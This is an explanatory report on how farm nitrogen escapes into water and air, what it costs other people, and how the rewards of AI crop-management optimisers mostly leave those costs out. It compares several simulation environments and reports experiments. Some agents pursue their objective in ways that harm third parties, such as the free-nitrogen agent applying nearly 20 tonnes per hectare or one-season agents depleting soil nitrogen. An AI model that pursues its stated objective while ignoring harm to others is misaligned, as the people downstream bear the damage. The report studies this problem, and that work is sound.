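# Side effects of AI optimisers in farm management and lessons from nitrogen policy

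## How does nitrogen leave a farm, and why does the farmer not pay for it?

A farm optimiser is software that chooses or recommends farm actions, such as how much fertiliser or water a field gets, to maximise a stated objective, usually yield or profit. Some farm optimisers are statistical models that researchers fit to field trials. Others learn by trial and error in a crop simulator, a computer model of soil, weather and plant growth. Deciding how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply is an obvious use for such software, because nitrogen is often the nutrient that most limits a crop and the best amount varies between fields and years. Part of the nitrogen that farmers apply ends up in groundwater, rivers and air, where it harms other people. Governments have been trying to limit this harm for about forty years. It is hard to account for in either an optimiser's objective or a law, because it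 comes from many farms at once, appears late, and is rarely measured at its source.

### Where the nitrogen goes

Nitrogen changes form in the soil, and its form largely determines how it leaves the farm. The Second Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel (2026), which advises California's State Water Resources Control Board, describes these changes. Microbes that decompose organic matter release surplus nitrogen as ammonium. In soil with enough air, other microbes soon turn the ammonium into nitrate, and crops take up both. When the decomposing material holds more than about 20 parts of carbon to one of nitrogen, microbes instead take ammonium and nitrate from the soil water and build them into their cells.

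Nitrate moves freely with water, so rain or irrigation water that sinks past the roots carries it away. This is called nitrate leaching, and agronomists express it in kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Surface runoff carries nitrogen more directly to ditches and streams. In waterlogged soil, microbes that lack oxygen turn nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas and nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Where urea or ammonium fertiliser lies on the surface, some of it escapes as ammonia. Good timing and placement reduce these losses, but the panel considers some of them inevitable, partly because of rain and partly because irrigated farms have to wash salt out of the root zone, which also washes out nitrate.

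All of this obeys a mass balance. Nitrogen that enters a field must leave it or stay in it:

nitrogen applied + other inputs = nitrogen harvested + leaching + runoff + gases + change in the soil store

A farmer can know how much nitrogen was applied and, with a little more work, how much was harvested. The difference is the nitrogen surplus, which some regulators use as a stand-in for leaching. How much nitrogen leaves by each route is much harder to determine. Goodkind, Thakrar and colleagues (2023), in *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain*, estimated this for seven states of the US Midwest. They assigned a fixed share of the applied nitrogen to each harmful gas, subtracted the harvested nitrogen and a constant for nitrogen gas, and treated the rest as nitrate. On average, 8.2% of applied nitrogen left as ammonia, 1.7% as nitrous oxide and 27% as nitrate. They warn that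 the nitrate figure is probably too high for any single year, because some of the remainder stays in the soil for a while.

Tracer experiments avoid that problem. Researchers label fertiliser with nitrogen-15, a rare heavy form of nitrogen, and look for it later in crop, soil and water. At Rothamsted, the English research station with some of the world's longest-running field experiments, about half of the labelled fertiliser went into the crop, a quarter stayed in the soil and a quarter escaped by leaching or as gas, according to *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture*. Only about 1% of the labelled nitrogen applied in spring was still in the soil in autumn in mineral forms that could leach. So most of the nitrate that winter rain could wash out of those soils came from organic matter, which earlier fertiliser had helped to build up, rather than directly from that year's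 fertiliser.

The share of nitrogen that reaches the crop is called nitrogen use efficiency, and published values for it vary widely. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (Arya, Soale and Rekabdarkolaee, 2026) cites a global average of 30 to 40%. *Global-scale prevalence of low nutrient use efficiency across major crops* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps efficiency worldwide and finds that wheat and soybean exceed 50% but rice and maize do not. Much of the variation comes from differences in method. For Chinese grain, Liu and colleagues quote 27 to 37% from tracers or comparisons with unfertilised plots, and about 68% from dividing all the nitrogen in the harvest by all the nitrogen that went in. The lower figures count only crop nitrogen that came from this season's fertiliser, and a good part of the other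 two-thirds may still be in the soil rather than in rivers.

### Who bears the harm

Ammonia reacts in the air to form fine particles, and people downwind who breathe them run a higher risk of early death. Nitrous oxide warms the climate and thins the ozone layer, so its costs fall on everybody. Nitrate in groundwater is a problem for households with their own wells and for towns that must treat their supply. Nitrogen that reaches rivers feeds algae, and when the algae decay they use up the oxygen in the water, as happens every year in the Gulf of Mexico. The estimates of Goodkind and colleagues for Midwestern maize, in 2020 dollars, are these:

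| Form | Share of applied nitrogen | Damage per kg of nitrogen lost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 8.2% | $37.70–$85.10 (middle half of counties) | People downwind |
| Nitrous oxide | 1.7% | $105 | Everyone, through the climate |
| Nitrate | 27% | $0.99 | Users of groundwater |

Multiplying these figures gives very roughly $300 to $700 of damage from ammonia, $180 from nitrous oxide and only $27 from nitrate for every 100 kg of nitrogen applied. Across the whole region, the damage comes to $25.6 billion a year, six times what the farmers earn from the maize before subsidies. Ammonia accounts for 65% of that damage and nitrate for 3.6%.

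That is a surprising result, given how much nitrogen policy is about water, and I̶t depends heavily on what the price of nitrate includes.

The 99 cents per kilogram of leached nitrogen cover the treatment of drinking water (19 cents) and the cancer risk from drinking it (80 cents), but no damage to coastal waters. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, price the same kilogram at $18.54, nearly nineteen times as much. The 80 cents are also open to dispute, because Keeler, Gourevitch and colleagues (2016), in *The social costs of nitrogen*, judged the evidence on cancer inconclusive and put no price on nitrate below the legal limit for drinking water. They also point out that economists value air pollution by the deaths it causes and water pollution by the cost of cleaning the water, which makes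 the damage from air pollution look larger by comparison.

The damage nitrogen does depends at least as much on place as on its form. Keeler and colleagues estimated the damage from a kilogram of fertiliser nitrogen in each county of Minnesota and got values from less than a tenth of a cent to more than $10. Nitrate did most damage in the southeast and centre of the state, where the aquifers are vulnerable, and air pollution did most around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, where most people live. *Cost of reactive nitrogen release from human activities to the environment* (Sobota, Compton and colleagues, 2015) estimated the damage across the United States at $210 billion a year in the early 2000s, with a range of $81 billion to $441 billion. That total covers nitrogen from all human activities, including burning fuel, not just farming.

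### How long it takes to arrive

Legacy nitrogen stays in soil and groundwater and reaches wells and rivers years after it was applied. Van Meter and Basu (2015), in *Catchment Legacies and Time Lags*, distinguish two causes of this delay. Nitrogen stays in soil organic matter until microbes release it, and the water that then carries it takes time to travel underground. Their model reproduced the delay in an Iowa catchment (the land that drains to one river, lake or aquifer) after 41% of the area had been converted from row crops back to prairie.

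*Long-term fate of nitrate fertilizer in agricultural soils* (Sebilo and colleagues, 2013) provides the longest direct record, following labelled fertiliser for three decades from 1982. Crops took up 61 to 65% of it, and between 8 and 12% leaked towards groundwater and streams. More than a quarter of a century after application, 12 to 15% was still in the soil organic matter. Sebilo and colleagues expect the leak to continue for at least another fifty years. Nitrate is also stored below the soil, in the unsaturated rock and sediment above the water table. The modelled amount in that layer is still growing in most of the river basins in *Global patterns of nitrate storage in the vadose zone*.

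Researchers disagree about whether this stored nitrogen explains why rivers stay polluted. *Managing nitrogen legacies to accelerate water quality improvement* (2022) attributes to it part of the meagre return on billions of dollars of conservation spending. Castellano and David (2014), in *Long-term fate of nitrate fertilizer in agricultural soils is not necessarily related*, objected to using the fate of labelled fertiliser to draw conclusions about nitrate leaching in general. A tracer follows particular atoms, but a river's pollution depends on the total nitrogen that reaches it. Carleton and Sabo (2025), in *Accounting for legacy nitrogen stores does not improve the accuracy*, then tested the idea by comparing six models, some with stores of old nitrogen and some without, at 254 American river sites. Once they had penalised complexity, the simplest model, which has no delay, performed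 best.

Their result is weaker than it sounds, though, because Carleton and Sabo could not rule out delays of up to about a decade. Nitrogen inputs change so slowly that a river responding to this year's inputs looks much like one responding to inputs from several years ago. Most published estimates of the delay for rivers are under ten years, but Carleton and Sabo also cite one of 37 years for a small rural catchment in Britain. In *The implications of lag times between nitrate leaching losses and riverine loads*, McDowell, Simpson and colleagues (2021) could establish a delay for only 34 of 77 catchments in New Zealand, where policy requires improvement within five years. A change may be slow to appear even at the edge of the field. *Field-scale monitoring of nitrate leaching in agriculture* reports that cuts in fertiliser had little influence on measured leaching at first, probably because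 the soil kept releasing stored nitrogen.

### Why no bill reaches the farmer

A farmer pays for fertiliser but not for the nitrate that ends up in a neighbour's well. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. The textbook remedy is to charge the polluter for each unit of pollution. This is practical for a factory, because an inspector can put a meter on the pipe. It is harder for farm nitrogen, which is nonpoint-source pollution, meaning that it reaches water from many scattered places. An inspector who finds nitrate in a river cannot tell how much came from which farm, and the delays can be so long that the farmer responsible may have retired.

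AI safety researchers use a related concept, the side effect, which is a change in the world that an optimiser causes but its objective does not include. Not every side effect is an externality. A program that maximises yield and ignores the price of fertiliser will waste the farmer's money. This is a side effect but not an externality, because the farmer chose to follow the program and bears the cost. Nitrate lost from the farm under a program that maximises profit is both, because the program's objective does not include it and the harm falls on other people.

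A learning system's objective is a reward, a number that the system learns to maximise. Arya and colleagues use only grain yield as the reward, although their method then picks the option with the least nitrogen among those that yield about equally well. To include leaching in a reward, someone has to supply a number for it. In practice that number will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm, such as the amount of fertiliser applied or the nitrogen surplus.

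### An invented field

The following field is invented, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. If the farmer applies N kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, then

yield = 6,000 + 50N − 0.125N² kg/ha

leaching = 10 + 0.001N² kg/ha

Maize sells for $0.16 per kilogram, nitrogen costs $0.80 per kilogram, and each kilogram that leaches does $5 of damage to other people. All other costs are the same at every nitrogen rate.

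At an application rate of N, one more kilogram of nitrogen adds 50 − 0.25N kilograms of maize, worth 8 − 0.04N dollars. Yield therefore peaks at N = 200. A kilogram of nitrogen costs $0.80, and the economic optimum rate is the point where the extra maize is worth exactly that much, so 8 − 0.04N = 0.80 and N = 180. The same kilogram also adds 0.002N kilograms of leaching, which does 0.01N dollars of damage. If that damage is counted as a cost, the condition becomes 8 − 0.04N = 0.80 + 0.01N, and the optimum falls to N = 144.

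| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Maize sales minus fertiliser ($/ha) | Damage to others ($/ha) | Balance ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (damage counted) | 10,608 | 30.7 | 1,582.08 | 153.68 | 1,428.40 |
| 180 (highest profit) | 10,950 | 42.4 | 1,608.00 | 212.00 | 1,396.00 |
| 200 (highest yield) | 11,000 | 50.0 | 1,600.00 | 250.00 | 1,350.00 |

Cutting nitrogen from 180 to 144 kg costs the farmer $25.92 per hectare and spares other people $58.32 in damage. Society gains $32.40, but the farmer has no reason to cut, and a program that maximises the farmer's profit will recommend 180 kg. A good deal of nitrogen still leaches at 144 kg, but cutting further would cost more in lost maize than it would save in damage.

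Profit is nearly flat around its peak at 180 kg of nitrogen. Missing that rate by d kg costs the farmer 0.02d² dollars, so applying 20 kg too much costs $8, or half a percent of the return after fertiliser. The extra 20 kg also does $38 of damage to others. On this curve, applying 20 kg too little would also cost $8, so flatness alone does not explain why farmers err on the high side. But real yields often level off as nitrogen increases. If yield on the invented field stayed at 11,000 kg beyond 200 kg of nitrogen, applying 60 kg more than the economic optimum would cost $40, while applying 60 kg less would cost $72. A farmer who does not know the optimum therefore has a financial reason to apply extra nitrogen.

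Farmers do not know the optimal nitrogen rate for their fields. Palmero and colleagues analysed 49 maize trials from eight Midwestern states and could estimate an economic optimum for 32 of them. The optimum averaged 180 kg/ha but ranged from 101 to 261, and at a typical site the 95% interval around the estimate was about 81 kg/ha wide, even after harvest. Palmero and colleagues note that farmers typically apply more than the recommended rate to guard against yield loss. Using the same trials, Arya and colleagues found that average yield rises steeply at low nitrogen rates but hardly responds at moderate and high ones.

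Palmero and colleagues conclude that farmers could, with negligible risk, apply nitrogen at 12 to 16% below the rate that maximises yield. They call the risk negligible because the expected loss is small, at 0.5 to 1.4%, although they put the chance of losing some yield at 64 to 79%. In the bad case, a farmer would lose about $7 per hectare, while society would gain about $16.

The $5 is the weakest number in the invented field. Using Goodkind and colleagues' 99 cents instead would raise the rate that accounts for damage to about 172 kg/ha, close to what the farmer applies anyway. Using Palmero and colleagues' $18.54 would lower it to about 93 kg/ha. Palmero and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimated the gap between the farmer's optimum and society's in the Corn Belt at 28 and 70 kg/ha, and the invented gap of 36 kg/ha lies between these estimates. The invented field also leaves out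 ammonia and nitrous oxide. When Goodkind and colleagues included damage to air and climate, and assumed that every farmer had already switched to a fertiliser that loses little ammonia, the best rate for society was 63% below current use, with 14% less maize produced.

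## What are farm optimisers told to maximise?

The three nitrogen rates for the hypothetical field came from three different objectives, and the same algorithm could have found all of them. Researchers who build farm optimisers usually publish the objective they used, often as one line of algebra.

### The main kinds of system

The oldest kind of farm optimiser predicts the economic optimum nitrogen rate, which is the most profitable amount to apply. Agronomists apply several nitrogen rates to plots in many fields, fit a curve to the yields, and calculate the optimum from the curve. Newer versions use machine learning to predict the optimum for an untested field from its soil, weather and management. Arya and colleagues note that such models often beat classical regression in cross-validation but transfer poorly to new environments. Their objective is profit, though nobody has to write it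 down as a reward, because the correct answer for each field in the training data is its most profitable rate.

A variable-rate prescription tool does the same job within a field. It divides the field into zones, assigns each zone a rate, and produces a map that the spreader follows. Its objective depends on how the rates are set, which may be from a yield target or a profit calculation.

Reinforcement learning suits a series of decisions made through a season. A program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a crop simulator. At each step it observes part of the field's state, such as the growth stage, recent rain and the nitrogen applied so far. It then chooses an action, such as applying 40 kg of nitrogen or none, and receives a reward. The action and the weather change the simulated field's state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends, typically at harvest. The agent's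 rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward per episode. Training takes many seasons, and a real field supplies only one a year. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022) report using a million simulated seasons in *gym-DSSAT*, which turns the crop simulator DSSAT into a training environment for maize.

The newest kind of optimiser uses a language model as the agent. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning in three crop simulators: DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles. The model reads a description of the field every ten days or so and outputs an action. An ordinary neural network has inputs and outputs of fixed size, so it cannot run on a farm with different sensors or equipment. The language model rereads the list of measurements, the available actions and the objective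 at each step, so a user can change its instructions by editing text.

### What the rewards contain

Nearly all of these systems reward the crop and charge for the inputs. CropGym, an environment for Dutch winter wheat by Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), has one of the simplest rewards. Each week the agent applies between 0 and 120 kg of nitrogen fertiliser per hectare and receives

reward = grain growth − grain growth of an unfertilised crop − β × fertiliser applied

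with everything in kilograms per hectare. Subtracting an unfertilised crop that grows in the same weather corrects for good and bad years. The parameter β is the price of fertiliser in kilograms of grain. According to Overweg and colleagues, a β of about 1 matches the cost to a Dutch farmer, and a higher value makes the agent care more about the environment. They set it to 10 in their tests, without deriving that number from an estimate of damage.

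In gym-DSSAT the fertilisation reward leaves out yield altogether:

reward = nitrogen taken up by the crop − 0.5 × nitrogen applied

An extra kilogram of fertiliser therefore increases the reward if it raises the crop's uptake by more than half a kilogram. The reward is the same whether the rest stays in the soil or ends up in a well. Gautron and colleagues used expert knowledge to choose the factor of 0.5 as a compromise between agronomic, economic and environmental aims. They did not define the reward in money because the best policy would then change with prices.

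Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, use profit as the reward because it decides whether farmers adopt a practice. They object to including leaching in the reward because yield and leaching have no common unit and the weights are hard to choose. Their environment instead offers optional limits on the number of fertiliser applications, total fertiliser, leaching, ammonia loss and nitrogen emissions. With such limits, the agent must find the most profitable policy whose expected losses stay under the limit. This avoids putting a price on leaching, but someone must still choose the limit, and additional leaching below it does not reduce the agent's reward. Their reported fertilisation experiments maximise profit alone. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that their agents beat expert schedules by so much partly because the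 experts also had to respect environmental norms.

The default reward in *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) is a function of yield. Users can add penalties for exceeding limits on fertiliser cost, water use or surface runoff, and can in principle reward anything the simulator calculates. Solow and colleagues give the example of yield minus a constant times the sum of fertiliser and irrigation. The 2024 review *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* describes an environment built around SWAT, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, in which agents learn to raise yield while using less water and fertiliser.

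Limits on inputs can be unrelated to pollution. In *NDRL*, Xu and He (2025) trained two agents for cotton in Xinjiang and penalised them heavily when total nitrogen reached 250 kg/ha or irrigation reached 537 mm, the amounts applied to the control plots in their field trial. The rest of the reward consists of yield, a bonus for applying more than average when the crop is short of water or nitrogen, and a penalty for doing so when it is not.

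Researchers have included leaching in a reward before. According to Gautron and colleagues, the first reinforcement-learning agent for crop management dates to 1999, when Garcia trained one on wheat under pollution constraints. It failed to beat an expert. Wu and colleagues later combined yield, leaching and a fertiliser penalty in one reward. But most of the environments that other researchers build on leave leaching out of the reward, as the table shows. "Charged" means that the amount lowers the reward, "limit" means that users can switch on a restriction, and "observed" means that the agent receives the figure but is not rewarded for improving it.

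| System | Yield | Inputs | Leaching | Runoff | Nitrous oxide | Soil condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropGym | Rewarded | Charged | Absent | Water runoff observed | Absent | Nitrogen and moisture observed |
| gym-DSSAT, fertilisation | Observed; nitrogen uptake rewarded | Charged | Measured in tests only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CyclesGym, fertilisation | Rewarded as sales | Charged; optional limit | Optional limit | Absent | Optional limit on nitrogen emissions | Observed |
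| WOFOSTGym, default | Rewarded | Optional penalty | Absent | Optional penalty | Absent | Observed |
| AgriManager, default profit | Rewarded | Charged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nutrients and moisture observed |
| AgriManager, 19-year rotation | Rewarded as revenue | Absent | Absent | Absent | Observed | Nitrogen observed |
| June 2026 nitrogen method | Rewarded | Lowest nitrogen among near-equal yields | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
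| NDRL, cotton | Rewarded | Capped; bonus or penalty by crop stress | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The 2026 method, by Arya and colleagues, uses a tolerance instead of a price for nitrogen. The tolerance is how far a yield can fall below the best and still count as about equal to it. They tried several tolerances and found that about 10 bushels per acre (628 kg of maize per hectare) was a reasonable compromise.

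Most of these objectives in effect set a minimum amount of extra maize that each kilogram of nitrogen must produce, so we can work out how much nitrogen an optimiser would recommend under each one on the invented field. The optimiser keeps adding nitrogen until one more kilogram would produce less than that minimum.

| Objective | Charge per kg of nitrogen (kg of maize) | Recommended nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) |
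|---|---|---|---|
| Yield alone | 0 | 200 | 50.0 |
| CropGym, β = 1 | 1 | 196 | 48.4 |
| AgriManager, default profit | 3.5 | 186 | 44.6 |
| Profit at the invented prices | 5 | 180 | 42.4 |
| CropGym, β = 10 | 10 | 160 | 35.6 |
| Tolerance of 5 bushels per acre | None | 150 | 32.5 |
| Profit minus leaching damage | 14 at the optimum | 144 | 30.7 |
| Tolerance of 10 bushels per acre | None | 129 | 26.7 |

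So a reward with no leaching term can still produce a rate close to the best one for society, or even below it. On this field a β of 14 would produce exactly the best rate, but only if each kilogram of nitrate does $5 of damage. At Goodkind and colleagues' figure of $0.99, the right β would be about 7, and at Palmero and colleagues' $18.54, about 27. The tolerance is just as arbitrary. At the invented maize price, 10 bushels per acre is worth about $100 per hectare, which is a large loss to ask a farmer to accept, even if the neighbours benefit.

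The invented field also makes these rewards look better than they would in a real field, because its leaching depends only on how much nitrogen the farmer applies. Real leaching also depends on when the nitrogen is applied and how much it rains afterwards. In the gym-DSSAT tests, the trained agent applied 28% less nitrogen than an expert schedule, yet simulated leaching barely changed, at 18.3 kg/ha for the agent and 18.0 for the expert schedule. Even the unfertilised crop lost 15.9 kg/ha. Gautron and colleagues describe the agent's leaching as slightly lower than the expert schedule's, but their own figures put it slightly higher. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between seasons.

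### AgriManager and its alternative objectives

AgriManager's default objective for a growing season is

profit = yield − 3.5N − 5.5P − 2.25K − 0.05W

where N, P and K are the kilograms of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium applied per hectare, W is irrigation in millimetres, and profit is in kilograms of crop. The language model receives the formula in its instructions, together with advice to apply an input only if it expects the extra yield to exceed the input's cost. That is the definition of the economic optimum rate in plain words, and a model that follows it perfectly will ignore every cost that falls on somebody else.

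The first of three alternative objectives rewards yield alone. The second, water stewardship, rewards yield relative to a reference level and penalises irrigation, with steep extra penalties if yield falls below 80% of the reference or irrigation exceeds 500 mm. The third, nutrient stewardship, keeps the yield floor and penalises both excessive use of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium and nutrient stocks that end the season outside a target range. None of the three directly includes leaching, runoff or gases, but nutrient stewardship comes closest because autumn and winter rain can wash out nitrogen left in the soil at harvest.

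Gui and colleagues tested whether a trained model would follow an objective it had not seen in training. They trained one version on yield alone, then gave it the nutrient objective in its instructions. Its average score was 0.34, compared with −1.01 for the untrained model and −2.87 for applying nothing, and it beat the untrained model in all three training runs. This suggests that an environmental objective could be added later by editing the instructions, but higher yield could account for most of the gain, with no better care of the soil's nutrients. Without inputs, yield was about 5% of the reference, and in the water objective, whose formula is explicit, a yield that low reduces the score by 2.25 points.

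The language models were set up either to reason briefly before acting or to give only the action. Without reasoning, training often stalled with the model applying almost no inputs when the reward deducted their cost. On potatoes in ordinary weather, the reasoning model earned the equivalent of 8.55 tonnes per hectare after input costs. The model without reasoning earned 0.096 tonnes, the same as an untreated field. Gui and colleagues call inaction a stable basin of the profit objective, meaning that training tends to settle there.

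Their baseline figures suggest why. A scripted programme of fertiliser and irrigation, based on agronomic guidance, earned a reward of only 0.029 tonnes on the same potatoes, less than doing nothing. An agent that starts near zero apparently has to find a much better combination of inputs before its reward rises at all. Once all its attempts look alike, it has little left to learn from, and a filter that removes attempts with similar rewards ended some runs early.

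The stall did not occur in every setup. Models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models on the 19-year rotation, where inputs cost nothing. They also learned normally when trained for maize profit in DSSAT or Cycles alone, and even in WOFOST when they controlled only nitrogen and water and the simulator assumed ample phosphorus and potassium. In a single pair of runs with a different language model, Llama-3.2-3B, the version without reasoning did better on most of the WOFOST tasks. Still, low fertiliser use can be a misleading way to judge an optimiser. An agent may apply very little nitrogen because its training failed, which gives no reason to expect restraint once someone fixes the training.

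### Soil and the planning horizon

An agent whose episode ends at harvest gains nothing by leaving the soil in good condition, unless the reward has a term for the soil's final state. By then, the soil may have lost organic matter or topsoil, heavy machinery may have compacted it, and phosphorus may have built up. The soil may also hold nitrate that the crop did not use and that winter rain could wash out.

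In the gym-DSSAT results, the expert schedule applied 116 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Multiplying average yield by the average nitrogen content of the grain gives about 63 kg in the harvest, against 13 kg without fertiliser, so the fertiliser added roughly 50 kg to the grain. It added about 2 kg to leaching before the crop matured. That leaves more than 60 kg unaccounted for when the episode ended, in stalks, leaves and roots, in the soil, or in the air. Some of it would feed the next crop and some would leach in winter, after the simulation had stopped.

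Soil compaction depends on how often machines cross the field and in what conditions, and a reward that leaves out the cost of each pass encourages more passes. The gym-DSSAT agent fertilised 5.7 times a season on average, compared with three times for the expert. Turchetta and colleagues also found that their agents fertilised more often than most farmers would. When they added a fixed cost of $50 per hectare for each application, the agents fertilised less often. The cost represents labour and machinery, but fewer passes would also reduce compaction.

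Land tenure affects who bears the harm from soil damage. A farmer who owns the land and plans to stay bears most of the loss when soil organic matter declines, so the loss is a side effect of a one-season objective but largely not an externality. A tenant on a short lease can leave the damage to the landlord or the next tenant. Phosphorus that washes into a lake and nitrate that reaches a well harm other people, whoever owns the field. A longer planning horizon helps with harm that falls on the farmer, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce harm to other people.

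CyclesGym provides the clearest evidence on time horizons. Turchetta and colleagues trained agents to fertilise maize over one, two or five years in Pennsylvania weather, and also tested the one-year agent over the longer periods. Average profits, in dollars per hectare per year, were as follows.

| Policy | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained for the same period | 2,050 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
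| Agent trained for one year | 2,050 | 1,930 | 1,740 |
| Fixed schedule from Pennsylvania advice | 1,860 | 1,650 | 1,570 |
| No nitrogen | 740 | 470 | 380 |

Over five years, the one-year agent earned 14% less than an agent trained for the full period. This is probably because an agent trained only on the first year can rely on the nitrogen already in the soil and never learns what happens when it runs low. Without fertiliser, profit halves over five years as the crop uses up that nitrogen (bottom row).

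The comparison measures profit, so it does not show whether the longer horizon reduced nitrogen losses, and it may well have increased them. The five-year policy that Turchetta and colleagues plot applies substantially more nitrogen than either of their expert schedules. A long horizon can also make over-application cheaper, because surplus nitrogen that stays in the soil is no longer wasted.

When the agent chooses the crop, a longer horizon changes what it plants. Soybeans fix nitrogen from the air and leave some of it for the next crop, a benefit that a one-season objective leaves out. In the CyclesGym planning task, the agent chose between maize and soybeans each year, without fertiliser, and learned to grow mostly soybeans with an occasional year of maize. In a similar 19-year task in AgriManager, a scripted alternation of the two crops brought in revenue of $28,555, compared with $10,891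 for planting maize as early as possible every year. The trained language model reached $29,826.

In that same task, the model's instructions each year list the soil's organic nitrogen, nitrate and ammonium, and its losses as nitrous oxide and ammonia. But the objective is crop revenue, which gives the model no reason to reduce the harm those losses do to others. These agents use soil information to decide what the crop needs. When Gui and colleagues hid soil nutrients and moisture from a model on a one-season maize task, its score fell from over 5 to 0.94, on a scale where a simple scripted schedule scores 1. On the invented field, a farmer who plans ahead would value a kilogram of nitrate kept in the soil at no more than $0.80, the price of replacing it, while a kilogram that escapes does $5 of damage to others.

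Some objectives address soil health directly, such as AgriManager's nutrient stewardship. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency* describes another, a reward for nitrogen use efficiency that aims to prevent soil mining, in which crops remove more nutrients than farmers put back. Cutting fertiliser too far causes soil mining, and a reward that only penalises input use encourages such cuts as long as the season's yield holds up. Neither objective covers erosion or compaction.

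### The warning about yield

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture*, Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) warned that models built to maximise short-term yield might ignore environmental consequences, and so lead to overuse of fertiliser and, in the long run, soil erosion.

Taken literally, the warning applies to only part of the field. WOFOSTGym's default and AgriManager's yield option reward yield without charging for inputs. *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* also finds that maintaining, increasing and predicting yield is the overarching goal of reinforcement-learning research on crop management. By contrast, CropGym, gym-DSSAT, CyclesGym and AgriManager's default all charge for fertiliser, and the method of Arya and colleagues prefers using less of it. But charging for inputs corrects only the waste the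 farmer would have paid for anyway.

The warning's other claim, that such models ignore environmental consequences, is more accurate. No system in the audit rewards lower leaching, runoff or nitrous oxide by default. Developers can reasonably reply that farmers will not adopt software that costs them money, and that both CyclesGym and WOFOSTGym let users add environmental terms. But researchers tend to reuse existing reward functions, so a default can shape many later agents whose developers never considered leaching. *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management* (2024), for example, took its fertilisation and irrigation rewards from gym-DSSAT and its reward for the combined task from an earlier profit function by Tao and colleagues.

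Whether an optimiser overuses nitrogen depends on what farmers would otherwise have done, as well as on its objective. Neither the gym-DSSAT reward nor the CyclesGym reward contained a term for leaching, yet the gym-DSSAT agent used 28% less nitrogen than the expert schedule, while many of the CyclesGym agents used substantially more than theirs. None of these objectives includes erosion, and none of the experiments measured it.

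## What do trained agents do with nitrogen in simulation?

Researchers can find out how much a reward matters by training the same kind of agent on the same simulated field several times and changing only the reward. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Unlike many later studies, theirs also reported how much nitrate leached.

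### Five rewards for one field

Tao and colleagues used gym-DSSAT to simulate two maize seasons, one in Florida in 1982 and one in Zaragoza, Spain, in 1995. Each day the agent could apply up to 160 kg of nitrogen per hectare, in steps of 40, and up to 24 mm of irrigation, in steps of 6. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It received 28 variables from the simulator every day, including the amount of nitrate that had leached. Over a season, its reward was

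reward = a × yield − b × nitrogen applied − c × irrigation − d × nitrate leached

with these weights:

| Reward | a (yield) | b (nitrogen) | c (irrigation) | d (leaching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.158 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Free water | 0.158 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Free nitrogen | 0.158 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Double nitrogen price | 0.158 | 1.58 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Leaching penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

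The first four rewards are in dollars per hectare. For comparison, Tao and colleagues simulated a Florida production guide, which prescribes 360 kg of nitrogen in four doses and an inch of water every three to ten days. The Florida results follow, with profit at normal prices in the last column.

| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Yield (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
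| Production guide | 360 | 394 | 10,772 | 213 | 984 |
| Profit agent | 200 | 120 | 10,852 | 36 | 1,425 |
| Free-water agent | 200 | 732 | 11,244 | 59 | 813 |
| Free-nitrogen agent | 19,920 | 108 | 10,865 | 6,205 | about −14,000 |
| Double-price agent | 160 | 102 | 10,358 | 35 | 1,398 |
| Leaching-penalty agent | 200 | 138 | 10,926 | 39 | 1,417 |

The profit agent's reward is 0.158 × 10,852 − 0.79 × 200 − 1.1 × 120, or 1,715 − 158 − 132 = $1,425. That is about $440 more than the guide's reward. The agent saved $301 on water and $126 on nitrogen, and earned $13 more from maize.

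Leaching fell by 83%, although the profit reward has no term for it. The price of fertiliser acted as an unintended penalty on leaching, because nitrogen that washes away costs money and does nothing for the crop.

The explicit penalty did not reduce leaching further. It penalised each kilogram of leached nitrate by the value of 25 kg of maize, about $4, yet the agent trained with it leached 39 kg, slightly more than the profit agent. One possible reason is that the fifth reward also penalised water use less. A millimetre of irrigation offset the value of 7 kg of maize under the profit reward but only 5 kg under the leaching penalty, and the agent used 15% more water. Training was also imperfect. When Tao and colleagues scored the profit agent on the leaching-penalty reward, it got 1,673, more than the 1,651 of the agent they had trained on that reward. They evaluated one trained policy per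 reward and warn that it may not be the best from training. With better training, the penalty might have had some effect.

Applying less nitrogen may not have been able to reduce leaching much further. Doubling the price of nitrogen cut its use from 200 to 160 kg but lowered leaching by only 1 kg. Most of the remaining leaching probably came from nitrogen already in the soil or from badly timed rain. Water use also affected leaching. The free-water agent applied the same 200 kg of nitrogen as the profit agent, but its leaching was 64% higher.

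### What happens when nitrogen is free

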